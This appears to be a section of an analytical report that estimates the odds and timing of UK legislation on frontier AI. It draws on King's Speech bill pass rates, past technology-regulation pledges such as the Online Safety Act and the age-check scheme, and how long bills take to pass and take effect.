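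The four successes also had advantages that the AI pledge lacks. The previous Conservative government had introduced bills on smoking, football and renting, but none passed before the 2024 election. Labour could start from text that officials had drafted and MPs had debated. The water pledge had no earlier bill, but it strengthened existing regulators. Cowley quotes the political scientist Richard Rose: "Policymakers are heirs before they are choosers." On frontier AI, Labour inherited neither a government bill nor a regulator responsible for overseeing the companies.

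## How many bills announced in a King's Speech become law

Every bill on the list that accompanies a King's Speech is meant to become an Act, whereas many manifesto promises need no new law, so the list gives a clearer measure of how often pledges become law. The listed bills are also further along than manifesto promises, because the government has already included them in its programme.

An announced bill can fail to become law because ministers never introduce it, or because they introduce it but fail to get it through both Houses. This gives three pass rates: from announcement to introduction, from introduction to Royal Assent, and from announcement to Royal Assent. If ministers announce 100 bills and introduce 80, and 72 become law, the rates are 80%, 90% and 72%.

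### Session by session

The fullest record covers the speech of December 2019. *Queen's Speech 2021*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Kelly, 2021), gives the status of each of the 36 bills on the government's official list when the session ended in April 2021. Parliament had passed 25. Three unfinished bills went over to the next session, two of them merged into one policing bill. Ministers had published one bill only as a draft and had not introduced the other seven.

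Of the 29 bills on the official list for the May 2021 Queen's Speech (Rees-Mogg, 2021), 20 became law. A year after the speech, the House of Commons Library named five that ministers had not taken forward. The other four were unfinished, and three of them appear in *The Queen's Speech 2022*, the law firm Kennedys' preview of the next session.

| Session | Announced | Introduced | Royal Assent by end of session | Introduced, as share of announced | Royal Assent, as share of introduced | Royal Assent, as share of announced |
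|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 26 | – | 13 | – | – | 50% |
| 2019–21 | 36 | 28 | 25 | 78% | 89% | 69% |
| 2021–22 | 29 | 24 | 20 | 83% | 83% | 69% |
| 2022–23 | 38 | 31 | at most 22 | 82% | at most 71% | at most 58% |
| 2024–26 | 40 | 36 | at most 31 | 90% | at most 86% | at most 78% |

The other sessions since 2010 are missing because calculating the share of bills that became law requires a record of what happened to each bill as well as a count of those announced, such as the 21 new bills of 2010 or the 27 of 2017.

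The figures for 2015–16 come from Freeguard's *Getting their acts together*, an Institute for Government article that doesn't count introduced bills. The number of Acts rises from 13 to 15 if it includes a Northern Ireland bill that became two Acts and measures that ministers only alluded to in the speech. Freeguard suggests that the government's small Commons majority may explain that session's low output. Labour has a large majority, so the later rows are a better guide.

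Fowler (2023) found in *What is the state of the Government's legislative programme* that by July 2023 ministers had introduced 31 bills from the 2022–23 speech, and 14 of them (45%) had become law. Eight more government bills were in their second House, and all eight passed that autumn. Not all of those eight came from the speech, so fewer than 22 of the speech's bills became law that session.

The 2024–26 figure is also an upper limit. In January 2026, LabourList's *How much progress has Labour made on its King's Speech commitments?* (2026) counted 21 of the 40 bills as law and 15 as in progress, leaving four that ministers had not introduced. (The article's opening line gives seven in progress, but 15 fits the rest of the record better.) Five of the 15 were unfinished when the session ended in April, judging by the bills listed as returning in the Institute for Government's *Ten things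 we learned from the King's Speech 2026* (2026). If the other ten all became law by then, the total is 31.

The five rows add up to at most 111 Acts from 169 announced bills, or 66%. The number of announced bills is also slightly uncertain. Freeguard, using newspaper data, counts 45 bills in the 2005 speech, while the institute now counts 50. Some counts also include bills that ministers promised only in draft, which lowers the rate.

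These rates count a bill as a failure if it is unfinished at the end of a session, although many such bills pass soon afterwards. By the time of the 2024 election, Parliament had passed 32 of the 36 bills from December 2019 (89%), counting those that became law under a new name or inside a larger Act. The Online Harms Bill, for instance, became the Online Safety Act 2023. On the same basis, 25 of the 29 bills from May 2021 had passed (86%). The two lists share several bills, so they are not independent evidence, but together they suggest that a named bill has about a 70% chance of passing in its first session and almost a 90% chance of passing within a few years. Both lists come from the same parliament, which lasted more than four years and gave the government a comfortable majority.

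Counting the Telecommunications (Connectivity) Bill among the four failures from 2019 is misleading, because the policy went ahead without it. Ministers never introduced the bill because they decided to require fast broadband in new homes through regulations under the Building Act 1984 instead.

### Named bills, drafts and looser promises

Some promises in a King's Speech have no bill behind them. In the official text of *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), some commitments are followed in brackets by the name of the bill that would carry them out, and others are not.

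The lists of 2019, 2021 and 2024 contain 101 named bills, excluding the four that Labour promised only in draft. At most 76 of the 101 (75%) passed in the session for which ministers announced them.

Bills promised in draft rarely pass in the same session. The Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* lists four draft bills, on company audit, leasehold, equal pay for ethnic minorities and disabled people, and conversion practices. These are almost certainly the four bills that LabourList found ministers had not introduced. Leasehold reform returned as a full bill in 2026. The ban on conversion practices was promised in draft again.

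Draft bills that ministers publish are much more likely to become law. Kelly, the Commons Library's 2022 briefing and the Institute for Government together identify ten draft bills from 2016 to 2023. Parliament has since passed nine of them, or at least their main provisions. The exception is a bill to reform the public services ombudsman, which ministers announced in 2015 and published in draft in December 2016. The true rate is probably lower, because Kelly left out older drafts that the government had clearly abandoned.

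Delays can be long even when a draft bill is well received. In July 2018 the government published a draft bill to register the overseas owners of British property. A joint committee of MPs and peers called it "timely, worthwhile, and, in large part, well drafted" in May 2019. Ministers promised the bill again that December but had still not introduced it in May 2021. Parliament passed a law creating the register within three weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

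Looser promises are the hardest to measure. Kelly and the Commons Library name six subjects from the briefings for the 2019 and 2021 speeches that had no bill on the official list and did not get one during the session:

- the register of overseas owners
- espionage
- foreign national offenders
- renting
- victims of crime
- boycotts by public bodies

The Library listed only promises that ministers had not taken forward, so a rate of zero in six would understate how often they keep loose promises. By the 2024 election, Parliament had clearly legislated on three of the six: overseas owners, espionage and victims. Half is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of the chance that a loose promise leads to legislation over the rest of a parliament, and the chance in the first session is much lower. The line on AI in the 2024 speech was a loose promise, since ministers attached no bill to it.

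A government's commitment to a bill can also weaken over time. Ministers named a Renters' Reform Bill in December 2019, but by 2021 the briefing mentioned the subject without naming a bill. They introduced a bill in May 2023, which lapsed at the 2024 election, and a Labour government later passed a Renters' Rights Act. A forecast based only on the 2019 list would have given the Renters' Reform Bill the same odds as the Fisheries Bill, which passed in 2020.

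### Speeches and Acts over a century

Bill counts cover only a few recent sessions. *Keeping party programmes on track* (Bevan, John and Jennings, 2011) examines the period from 1911 to 2008. It sorts Acts of Parliament and the contents of each speech from the throne by policy topic, then uses a statistical model that follows many topics over many years at once to test whether Parliament passes more Acts on a topic after the government gives it more room in its speeches.

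Research has found a link, though an imperfect one, between the King's Speech and the laws that follow. The link grew stronger over time under Conservative governments and weaker under Labour and other governments.

This can't be converted into a pass rate, because an Act on health counts towards the health topic whether or not ministers had mentioned that bill, and a speech can discuss a topic at length without promising any legislation. The result for Labour is a mild reason for caution about its promises, but the data stop in 2008. The count in the table deserves more weight because it is more recent and more direct, and Labour's ceiling of 78% for 2024–26 is the highest there.

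### Why introduced bills seldom fail

Every government bill since 1986 has passed second reading, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament*. In 1986, MPs rejected a bill to relax the law on Sunday trading. Governments owe this record partly to their majorities, but they also control most of the Commons timetable and can give way on a clause to save the rest of a bill. They also choose which bills to introduce, and often leave out those likely to be defeated.

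When an introduced bill fails, it is usually because ministers dropped it. The Johnson government introduced a Schools Bill in 2022, and its successors abandoned it. A later bill on the Chagos Islands, an Indian Ocean territory that Britain had agreed to hand to Mauritius, was in Parliament when the United States withdrew its support for the deal. Officials then admitted that the bill had run out of time (The Guardian, *UK forced to shelve Chagos Islands legislation after US dropped support*, 2026). Ministers did not revive it in the next King's Speech.

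Ministers can quietly drop a bill before it is introduced, because there is no vote to lose and they can say they still intend to legislate. Many bills are also not ready when they are announced. Fowler blames the slow progress of the 2022–23 programme partly on poor preparation of bills and partly on political and economic instability.

In Fowler's figures, 80% of the government bills that were not in the speech had become law by July 2023, against 45% of those that were. The gap reflects the type and timing of the bills, not any effect of announcing them. The unannounced group includes the routine finance and supply bills that the government needs every year to raise and spend money, and Parliament deals with these quickly. Ministers had also introduced a batch of speech bills late in the session and arranged almost at once to carry most of them over to the next session.

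Unannounced bills made up 25 of the 56 government bills in that session and 8 of the 23 government Acts in 2015–16. So a government can pass a law on AI without first naming it in a King's Speech, and it could do so quickly in an emergency, as it did with the register of overseas owners. But an unannounced bill must displace another from the programme, and most such bills are routine or urgent.

### When a session, a parliament or a premiership ends

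Governments now carry over more bills to the next session than the two or three a year that the Cabinet Office describes as normal, so prorogation, the formal end of a session, stops fewer bills than it otherwise would. They carried over six in 2021, five in 2022 and seven in 2026. Fowler had already counted six in July 2023, and the bill on renting was likely to follow.

The end of the session also pushes bills through, because the two Houses have to settle any dispute over a bill before then. Vaz (2026), a Labour MP, reported 50 Acts from the 2024–26 session, with more receiving Royal Assent on its final day, including the government's law on schools and children's wellbeing. A bill that reaches its second House by the spring therefore has a good chance of becoming law, while one still waiting for its first debate will probably be delayed by a year.

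Early elections do more damage, because ordinary bills cannot be carried over into a new parliament. The King's Speech of November 2023 contained 21 bills, according to PoliticsHome. When Rishi Sunak called the election for July 2024, bills on football, smoking, renting, arbitration and data protection fell, and ministers had not yet introduced a promised bill on security at public venues. In total, more than six of the 21 bills failed. Labour put its own versions of the six named here in its first King's Speech, and all of them have since become law, so an election does less damage to bills that both main parties want.

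In 2022 Boris Johnson's government announced a legislative programme that Liz Truss and then Rishi Sunak inherited. Fox and Fowler (2023) recorded in *Legislative logjam* that only 22 of the 51 government bills introduced had become law after a year. Ministers never introduced the promised bills on higher education, modern slavery and transport. The changes of prime minister do not fully explain this, because the economy was also in trouble that year and some bills were badly prepared.

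The change of prime minister in 2026 is a second case. In May, with Keir Starmer's position in doubt, the Financial Times warned that the new programme was already "in danger of being overtaken by events" (quoted in The Week, *What's in the King's Speech?*). Burnham replaced Starmer in July. When Parliament returned in September, MPs and peers continued work on several bills he had inherited, including those on elections, cyber security, the armed forces and officials' duty to tell the truth (Hansard Society, *Parliament Matters Bulletin*, 2026). Bills already before Parliament seem to survive a change of leader fairly well. Promises not yet turned into bills are more at risk, because a new prime minister can drop them without withdrawing any legislation. Burnham could also take up a promise that Starmer had neglected.

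### Private members' bills

MPs and peers who are not ministers can introduce their own bills, known as private members' bills, and the low success rate of these bills shows how much government backing matters. Members introduced more than 2,500 between 2010 and 2024, according to the Institute for Government, and 110 (about 4%) became law.

Private members' bills rarely lose a vote. Only one faced a vote at second reading in the last parliament. Most run out of time, because the Commons sets aside just 13 Fridays a session for them (Hansard Society, *Why are Private Members' Bills debated on a Friday?*, 2022). Only a quarter of those introduced since 2010 have had a second reading debate scheduled. Members are also introducing more of them, up from 0.6 per sitting day in 1997–98 to 1.7 in 2023–24, so more bills now compete for the same few hours.

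Whether a private member's bill passes depends a good deal on its type. Each session, 20 MPs win priority for those Fridays in a ballot. Other MPs can make a ten-minute speech in favour of a bill, or simply present one without speaking. From 1979 to 1987, 114 private members' bills passed, of which 64 came from the ballot and only four from ten-minute speeches, according to the House of Commons Information Office's *The Success of Private Members' Bills* (2015).

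Some of the 4% of private members' bills that become law also succeed because ministers back them. The Conservatives never introduced the Employment Bill they promised in 2019, but in 2023 they backed a private member's bill that enacted one of its planned measures, a right to unpaid leave for carers. Without government help, a bill can fail even after winning a majority in the Commons, as the assisted dying bill did when it ran out of time in the House of Lords, New Law Journal reports. Going by the 4% rate, a backbencher's bill on frontier AI would have about a 1 in 25 chance of becoming law, and less if ministers opposed it.

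## What became of earlier UK pledges to regulate technology

The rates for King's Speech bills cover legislation of every kind, and promises to regulate technology may do better or worse than average. British parties have made enough of these promises since 2015 to check. It is fairer to start from the manifestos and see what happened to each promise, because starting from existing laws, such as the Online Safety Act 2023, and tracing them back would find only the promises that became law.

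Some of the failures are easy to miss because few voters noticed the promise. Nickson and colleagues report that when YouGov asked people after the 2019 election which Conservative commitments they could remember, 43% recalled something about Brexit, 22% recalled something about the NHS, and no other subject passed 10%.

### Thirteen promises from four manifestos

The winning manifestos of 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2024 all promised new rules for technology. The Conservative Party (2015) promised age checks on pornographic websites, in a manifesto that also promised to cut £10 billion of red tape. *The Conservative and Unionist Party Manifesto 2017* (2017) was the most ambitious and gave the digital economy its own chapter. In it, the party acknowledged that some people think governments should leave the internet alone, and answered, "We disagree." In 2019 the Conservatives repeated their central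 promise on online safety and added a review of gambling law. Apart from its pledge on frontier AI, the Labour Party (2024) mostly promised to build on existing rules.

The list includes promises to put a binding rule on a digital product, service or industry, or on a public body's use of digital technology. It excludes promises to build broadband networks or set up advisory bodies, and promises about goods that happen to be sold online, such as knives and concert tickets. It also excludes a 2015 promise to publish security rankings for smartphones, which would only have informed buyers. A promise that a party repeated has one row, dated from the first manifesto that included it. The frontier AI pledge is excluded because it is the case to be forecast.

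| Promise | Manifesto | Vehicle | Royal Assent | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks for pornography | 2015 | Digital Economy Act 2017 | April 2017 | Never | Ministers dropped it in October 2019 |
| Age ratings for all music videos | 2015 | Voluntary scheme | – | – | No binding rule |
| New law on communications data | 2015 | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | November 2016 | From December 2016 | Kept |
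| Regulation of online platforms | 2017, 2019 | Online Safety Act 2023 | October 2023 | March and July 2025 | Kept, late |
| Power to levy social media companies | 2017 | None | – | – | Not kept |
| New data protection law | 2017 | Data Protection Act 2018 | May 2018 | May 2018 | Kept |
| Right to have platforms delete data at 18 | 2017 | Same Act, with EU law | May 2018 | May 2018 | Kept |
| Digital receipts and clearer online terms | 2017 | No general duty | – | – | Not kept as promised |
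| Easier broadband switching | 2017 | Ofcom rules | – | September 2024 | Kept, late |
| Gambling law for the digital age | 2019, 2024 | Regulations under the Gambling Act 2005 | – | From April 2025 | Partly kept |
| Legal framework for police use of biometrics and AI | 2019 | None by the 2024 election | – | – | Not kept |
| Ban on creating sexual deepfakes | 2024 | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | June 2025 | February 2026 | Kept |
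| Coroners' access to technology companies' data | 2024 | Same Act | June 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Largely kept |

Seven of the 13 promises (54%) reached Royal Assent, and six of those took effect. Two more led to binding rules without a new Act. Ofcom, the communications regulator, made internet providers simplify switching, and ministers used powers dating from 2005 to limit stakes on online slot machines and charge gambling companies a levy. In total, eight promises (62%) have binding rules in force. Four produced no rule of the promised kind.

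Only five of the 13 pledges (38%) had rules in force before the end of the parliament in which the party first made the promise, though Labour's parliament is still running.

Several of these verdicts are debatable. The Online Safety Act charges large platforms fees to pay for Ofcom's work, which a generous scorer might count as a levy. A 2024 Act tightened the rules on subscription contracts, which overlaps with the promise of clearer terms. Two promises that narrowly missed inclusion in this count also became law fairly quickly. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health records, gained legal status in 2018, and a tax on the revenues of large digital companies followed in 2020. Adding both would raise the share reaching Royal Assent to nine in 15, or 60%.

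The two data protection promises also make the record look better than it is, but for a different reason. The EU had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which included the right to have data erased, in April 2016, a year before the manifesto. Britain was still a member, so the party was largely promising what EU law would require anyway. Without those two, five of 11 promises (45%) reached Royal Assent.

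### Commitments made outside manifestos

Ministers also make pledges in King's Speeches, white papers and statements to Parliament. Nobody keeps a complete register of these, and the ones that led to an Act are easier to remember, so a list of such pledges is likely to show a higher success rate than the manifesto list. The second column gives the date of the first firm commitment to legislate.

| Commitment | First promised | Vehicle | Royal Assent | In force |
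|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of telecoms networks | July 2019 | Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 | November 2021 | October 2022 |
| Security of connected products | January 2020 | Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | December 2022 | April 2024 |
| Competition in digital markets | November 2020 | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | May 2024 | January 2025 |
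| Data reform | May 2022 | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | June 2025 | In stages, main changes February 2026 |
| Automated vehicles | May 2022 | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | May 2024 | Main scheme planned for late 2027 |
| Online advertising | July 2023 | None | – | – |
| Cyber security of essential services | July 2024 | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament in autumn 2026 | – |
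| Audit reform (for comparison) | 2019 manifesto | Draft bill promised in 2022 and 2024 | – | – |

Five of the seven technology commitments (71%) have become law. One is still in Parliament. The government said in 2023 that it would legislate on illegal online advertising and on protecting children from harmful adverts, but it had introduced no bill by the 2024 election.

The product security Act is the simplest of the five. Makers of phones, cameras and other connected devices may no longer ship them with an easily guessed default password. They must also give people a way to report security flaws and state how long they will supply updates. Even so, the rules took effect more than four years after they were promised.

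Audit reform, though not technology regulation, is a useful comparison because it would constrain a few powerful firms, as the AI pledge would. Four accounting firms audit nearly all of Britain's largest companies. After the contractor Carillion collapsed in January 2018, three official reviews recommended changes. The 2019 manifesto promised reform, citing the failure of the travel company Thomas Cook. A white paper followed in 2021, and two successive governments promised a draft bill, but no bill had reached Parliament when the session ended in April 2026.

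### Online safety: eight years from promise to duty

The Conservatives' 2017 manifesto promised a legal framework under which regulators could fine or prosecute internet companies and order them to remove illegal content. The party then lost its majority. The Open Rights Group's *Digital Charter/Proposals* quotes the Queen's Speech of that June, which promised only "proposals for a new digital charter". The charter, published in 2018, placed no legal duty on anyone, and ministers presented it as a "programme of work", as quoted by the Institute for Government.

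Ministers said in May 2018 that they would legislate after all. In January 2019 Ian Russell spoke publicly about his daughter Molly, who had taken her own life at 14 after seeing posts about self-harm and suicide. The case put great pressure on the platforms and the government. A white paper in April 2019 proposed a legal duty of care, enforced by a regulator.

It took three more years for a bill to reach Parliament. The government held a consultation, chose Ofcom as the regulator, and published its final policy in December 2020 and a draft bill in May 2021. A joint committee of MPs and peers then examined the draft. The bill grew at each step, and the version introduced in March 2022 covered fraudulent advertising and commercial pornography sites, which the draft had left out.

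The Online Safety Bill was halfway through the Commons when Boris Johnson announced his resignation in July 2022, and MPs did not return to it until December. By then Rishi Sunak was prime minister, and ministers had removed its most disputed part, which would have made platforms address material that was legal but harmful to adults. In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative rebels forced ministers to toughen the bill by making senior managers criminally liable in some cases. WhatsApp and Signal objected to a power to have private messages scanned for images of child abuse, and said they would leave Britain rather than weaken their encryption. Ministers kept the power but told peers that Ofcom would use it only where the technology was feasible.

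The Online Safety Act received Royal Assent in October 2023. Its duties still depended on codes that Ofcom had to write, so platforms did not have to comply with the rules on illegal content until March 2025, or with the main rules on children until July 2025. Seven secretaries of state and four prime ministers had been responsible for the policy before it became law. Six and a half years separated the manifesto from the Act, and nearly five of them went by before the government introduced a bill in Parliament.

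### Age checks: an Act that never took effect

The Conservatives' promise, made before the 2015 election, to require age checks on porn sites looked easy to keep. According to ISPreview, a news site about internet providers, the idea had already appeared in government reports and had a fair amount of support among opposition politicians. Livingstone, who studies children's use of the internet, wrote before the election that the promise followed a largely successful campaign by the Daily Mail for filters on home internet connections. The plan was also fairly specific. BBC News' *Porn sites must have age checks, say Conservatives* reported that the Culture Secretary, Sajid Javid, proposed an independent regulator, fines, and a power to make internet providers block sites that refused to comply. Experts quoted in the article liked the idea but warned that it would be difficult to put into practice.

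Parliament acted quickly. Ministers introduced the Digital Economy Bill in July 2016, and it received Royal Assent in April 2017, days before Parliament dissolved for an election. By the usual academic standard, a researcher assessing the manifesto then could reasonably have marked the pledge as fulfilled.

Age checks for online pornography were due to start in April 2018. The government first had to appoint a regulator, and it chose the British Board of Film Classification, which had never supervised websites. Critics warned that companies checking ages could build up records of what people watched, so officials also had to design a privacy standard. Ministers moved the start to the end of 2018 and then to 15 July 2019. In June 2019 the Culture Secretary, Jeremy Wright, told MPs that officials had failed to notify the European Commission of the technical standards, as EU law required. This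 delayed the start by about another six months.

The scheme never started. In October 2019 Nicky Morgan, who had replaced Wright when Boris Johnson became prime minister, announced that the government would not bring this part of the Act into force and would pursue the same aim through its online safety plans. She did not need a vote, because the Act let ministers choose the starting date. The Online Safety Act later repealed the unused provisions. Most British users first faced compulsory age checks in July 2025, ten years after the promise, under a different law and a different regulator.

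### Digital markets: a regulator without powers

The rules on digital competition began with an expert review rather than a manifesto pledge. In 2018 the Treasury asked Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, to examine competition in digital markets. His panel reported in March 2019 that ordinary competition law acts too slowly against companies that control a gateway such as a search engine or an app store. It proposed a specialist unit to set rules of conduct in advance for companies with what it called strategic market status.

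The government committed itself to new competition rules for large digital platforms in November 2020. In April 2021 it opened the Digital Markets Unit inside the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator. Parliament had given the unit no new powers, so for more than three years its staff could study the markets and advise ministers but could not impose the rules. In the Queen's Speech of May 2022 the government promised only a draft bill, and it introduced a full one in April 2023.

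By then the likely targets were well known, because the authority had already published long studies of Google, Apple and Facebook. In November 2023, after lobbying by large technology companies, ministers amended the bill to let companies challenge the size of fines on the merits and to require the authority's interventions to be proportionate. Peers tried to undo some of these changes, and the two Houses were still arguing when Sunak called the 2024 election. They reached agreement in two days, and the Act received Royal Assent on 24 May 2024. The new regime began in January 2025, and the authority first used it in October 2025, when it gave Google strategic market status in search.

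The companies won changes to the bill but did not stop it. Both main parties supported competition policy, and smaller technology companies and news publishers lobbied hard for the bill.

### Data reform: three bills for one Act

Data reform was meant to remove some burdens on companies, whereas most rules in these lists add them. After Brexit the government wanted a lighter version of the data protection rules inherited from the EU, and consulted on one in September 2021. It promised a bill in the 2022 Queen's Speech and introduced it on 18 July 2022, 11 days after Johnson announced his resignation.

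The data bill's second reading was due in September 2022, but ministers postponed it when Liz Truss became prime minister that week. They withdrew the bill in March 2023 and introduced a new version with modest changes. The new version passed the Commons in November 2023 and had completed its committee stage in the Lords when the 2024 election ended the parliament. The digital markets bill was also in the Lords then, but it passed because the two Houses had only a few points left to settle, while the data bill still had two stages to go.

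Labour introduced a third version in October 2024. It reused much of the earlier text but left out several contested parts, such as a plan to narrow the definition of personal data. The bill received Royal Assent within eight months, even though peers held it up for weeks over AI companies' use of copyrighted work.

### What separated quick cases from slow ones

The clearest difference is an outside deadline. The communications data law replaced an emergency Act that expired on 31 December 2016, and Parliament finished with a month to spare. The Data Protection Act received Royal Assent two days before the EU regulation began to apply. Both Acts were long and contested, but missing either date would have left a gap in the law that ministers could not accept. These were the only two fixed legal deadlines on either list, and both were met. However, one was set by the EU, which no longer sets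 deadlines for British legislation.

Scandals prompted ministers to act, but the effect did not last. Molly Russell's case helped to produce a white paper within three months, but the Act took four more years. Carillion's collapse led to three reviews but no Act. A scandal seems to have more effect when a bill is already in Parliament. The data protection bill was in the Commons in March 2018 when newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, and ministers added stronger powers for the regulator within weeks.

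Support from both main parties helped several bills outlast the 2024 election, but it did not always lead to quick action. In 2019 the law firm Wiggin found "substantial unanimity between politicians who agree on very little else" on the need to change the Gambling Act, but the gambling review ran from December 2020 to April 2023, and the main new limits arrived in 2025. In 2024 both parties promised to criminalise making sexual deepfakes, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK election 2024* (2024). The ban was a narrow addition to an existing offence, since the law already covered sharing such images (Iptegrity, *Creation of deep fakes to be criminal offence under new law*), and it passed in a year.

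The effect of lobbying by the regulated companies is harder to judge, because ministers rarely admit that it changed their minds. The visible result is usually a weaker rule or a voluntary one. The gambling review was meant to deal with loot boxes, the packs of random items that players buy in video games, but in 2022 the government decided not to change the law and asked the games industry to regulate itself. Music companies likewise agreed to put age ratings on some of their online videos, and the promised requirement never came. A voluntary scheme lets a government say it has acted, which may be why two of the weakest outcomes on the manifesto list were voluntary schemes.

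The 2017 manifesto's proposed levy on social media failed. The manifesto cited gambling as its model, but ministers had been able to charge gambling companies a levy since 2005 and did not use that power until 2025. Even if Parliament had created the social media power on time, ministers might not have used it.

New ministers slowed several of these policies, and age checks and the first data bill ended under ministers who had not introduced them. The communications data law is a partial exception. The bill survived a change of prime minister in July 2016, but the new prime minister, Theresa May, had sponsored it as Home Secretary. A policy's fate may depend on whether the successor wants it, rather than on the change itself.

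### Why technology makes the work slower

Some causes of delay would affect any bill, but others are specific to technology. One is that the technology changes while the bill is being drafted. The government published its draft online safety bill 18 months before ChatGPT was released, and in November 2024 Ofcom had to write to companies to explain which chatbots the finished Act covered. Officials can avoid this by writing broad definitions, but these alarm more companies and give peers more to argue about.

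Rules for technology can also depend on tools that do not yet work. Age checks needed a way to prove someone's age without recording what they watched. Scanning encrypted messages needed a method that did not weaken the encryption, which most cryptographers thought impossible. A minister can promise such rules in a manifesto before officials know whether the tools can be built.

The Online Safety Act and the Automated Vehicles Act both needed further work after Royal Assent. Ofcom had to hire specialists and consult on thousands of pages of guidance before the online safety duties could start. The Automated Vehicles Act sets out who is responsible when a car drives itself, but officials still have to write the safety standards that a vehicle must meet.

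Five policies across the two lists created new regimes for companies that no regulator had previously supervised on the subject: age checks, online platforms, digital markets, connected products and automated vehicles. None was in force within four years of the first firm promise. The telecoms security Act, which extended Ofcom's oversight of companies it already regulated, took just over three years. Frontier AI belongs with the slower group because Labour inherited no regulator for it.

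### How little 13 cases can prove

Seven of the 13 promises reached Royal Assent, but a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. If the promises were independent draws from a larger population, a standard 95% interval for the true share would run from about 29% to 77%.

The promises are also not independent. Seven reached Royal Assent through only five Acts, and Conservative governments made 11 of the 13 promises during an unusually unstable period, with five prime ministers in eight years. A government with a large majority and fewer interruptions might have done better. Labour's two promises both became law within a year, but both were small changes that fitted into a bill ministers already had, and the list omits the largest technology promise in Labour's manifesto.

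The explanations are less reliable than the counts. Five yes-or-no factors (a deadline, a scandal, cross-party support, lobbying and a change of minister) can combine in 32 ways, which is more than the number of cases on the two lists combined. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because anyone who knows that a bill was slow can find a reshuffle or a lobbyist to blame. The group of five new regimes has the same weakness, because it was defined after the dates were known. The group's record is a reason to expect a slow start for any AI regulator, but a single quick counterexample would weaken it considerably.

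## How long enactment takes

Of the 20 technology promises above, 13 from manifestos and seven made elsewhere, 12 reached Royal Assent. Those 12 took from 11 months to more than six years, so a forecast with a deadline has to account for how long enactment takes as well as whether it happens.

The delay has three parts: from the promise to the introduction of a bill, from introduction to Royal Assent, and from Royal Assent to commencement. Ministers control most of the first and third. The bill is before Parliament only during the second, which for technology bills has often been shorter than the other two combined.

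### From promise to bill

Nobody seems to publish an average time between a promise and a bill. It would be hard to calculate because many promises have no clear date and some never lead to a bill.

The government's planning timetable shows how much delay bad timing can cause. Suppose ministers settled a policy in September 2026, just after the likely bidding period for the next session. Unless they could make the very strong case needed for a late bid, they would bid in mid-2027 for a session opening in about May 2028. Parliament would first see the bill about 20 months after ministers agreed the policy.

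Publishing a draft bill first adds several months, and ministers often resist the delay. Sargeant and Pannell (2022), in *The legislative process*, suggest this is partly because ministers fear their political fortunes will change before they can legislate.

A new government with bills ready can move much faster. Parallel Parliament's *Government Bills currently before Parliament* lists the bills of the 2024–26 session as they stood around 20 September 2025, with introduction dates for 31 of them. Three were routine supply Acts, and one was a railway bill from 2022 that follows a special procedure. Of the other 27, ministers introduced five on 18 July 2024, two weeks after the election, and 18 by the end of that year. Some had a head start, such as the arbitration bill, which the Conservatives had left unfinished. The list includes only promises that became bills, so a forecaster can't use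 it to estimate how long a typical promise waits.

Three technology policies from the previous section have clear dates for every step. The table gives the number of months between steps, counted from calendar month to calendar month.

| Policy | Promise to introduction | Introduction to Royal Assent | Royal Assent to main rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks for pornography | 14 | 9 | Never |
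| Digital markets | 29 | 13 | 8 |
| Online safety | 57 | 19 | 17 |

All three spent longer waiting for a bill than they spent in Parliament.

### In Parliament

The customary gaps between stages, as set out in the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, add up to about four weeks in the Commons and six in the Lords. In practice, an ordinary bill therefore needs at least ten weeks, plus time for committee sittings, recesses and any dispute between the Houses.

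Parliament can skip the usual gaps between a bill's stages in an emergency. It passed the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020 in a day, and in April 2025 it sat on a Saturday and passed a law to save a British Steel plant. The government needs the House of Lords to agree to this, because peers have to suspend a rule that limits how many stages a bill can go through there in a day. A serious AI incident could conceivably produce a law this quickly, but only if ministers already knew what they wanted it to require.

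Sixteen of the 27 bills on Parallel Parliament's list had become law by September 2025. Their median time from introduction to Royal Assent was 176 days. The fastest, which only let Roman Catholics hold a ceremonial post in the Church of Scotland, took 49 days, and the slowest two took 301 days each. In Canada, whose Parliament works in a similar way, Feldman and Brandstater (2023) found that government bills took over 250 days on average in the parliament just before the pandemic, the longest average in decades.

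### After Royal Assent

An Act's main provisions ordinarily start at least two months after it passes, but the wait has often been much longer for technology Acts. The digital markets and data reform Acts took about eight months to reach their main start dates, the telecoms security Act 11, the connected products Act 16 and the online safety Act 17. The main scheme for automated vehicles will have taken about three and a half years if it starts in late 2027 as planned.

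The Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026) cites a House of Lords Library estimate that 480 Acts passed between 1960 and 2020 contain at least one provision that ministers have never brought fully into force. When a member of the Lords asked in April 2026 how many Acts were still in this position, the minister gave no number and replied that each department keeps its own legislation under review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

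Even a signed start date can slip. In June 2026 the prisons minister signed an order to bring new prisoner-release rules into force on 2 September, but Burnham then became prime minister and announced a pause. The courts offer limited help. In 1995 the judges of the House of Lords held that ministers may not lawfully decide never to start a provision that Parliament has approved, but a court can't start it or order ministers to do so.

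### Why finished cases mislead

The median of 176 days for a bill's passage is too low because it leaves out the 11 bills that were still in Parliament when the list was made. By then, the bill to remove hereditary peers from the Lords had been in Parliament for 380 days, longer than any of the 16 bills that had finished.

Five of those 11 bills have later dates that are easy to trace. The bus services bill became law on 27 October 2025, after 314 days, according to UK Parliament. Beyond the Vote's *Royal Assent* (2026) lists three more bills that became law on 29 April 2026: victims and courts (357 days), crime and policing (428 days), and children's wellbeing and schools (498 days).

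The fifth, a narrow bill on what can count as personal property, took 447 days. It shows how much of a bill's passage is spent waiting. UK Parliament records that the bill reached the Commons on 12 May 2025. MPs gave it a second reading on 16 July and completed its remaining Commons stages on 19 November, so they considered it on two days in six months.

All five bills took longer to pass than the slowest of the 16, and including them raises the mean from 172 days to 229, or about seven and a half months. This figure is not final, because the six bills still missing include some recent ones that may have passed quickly.

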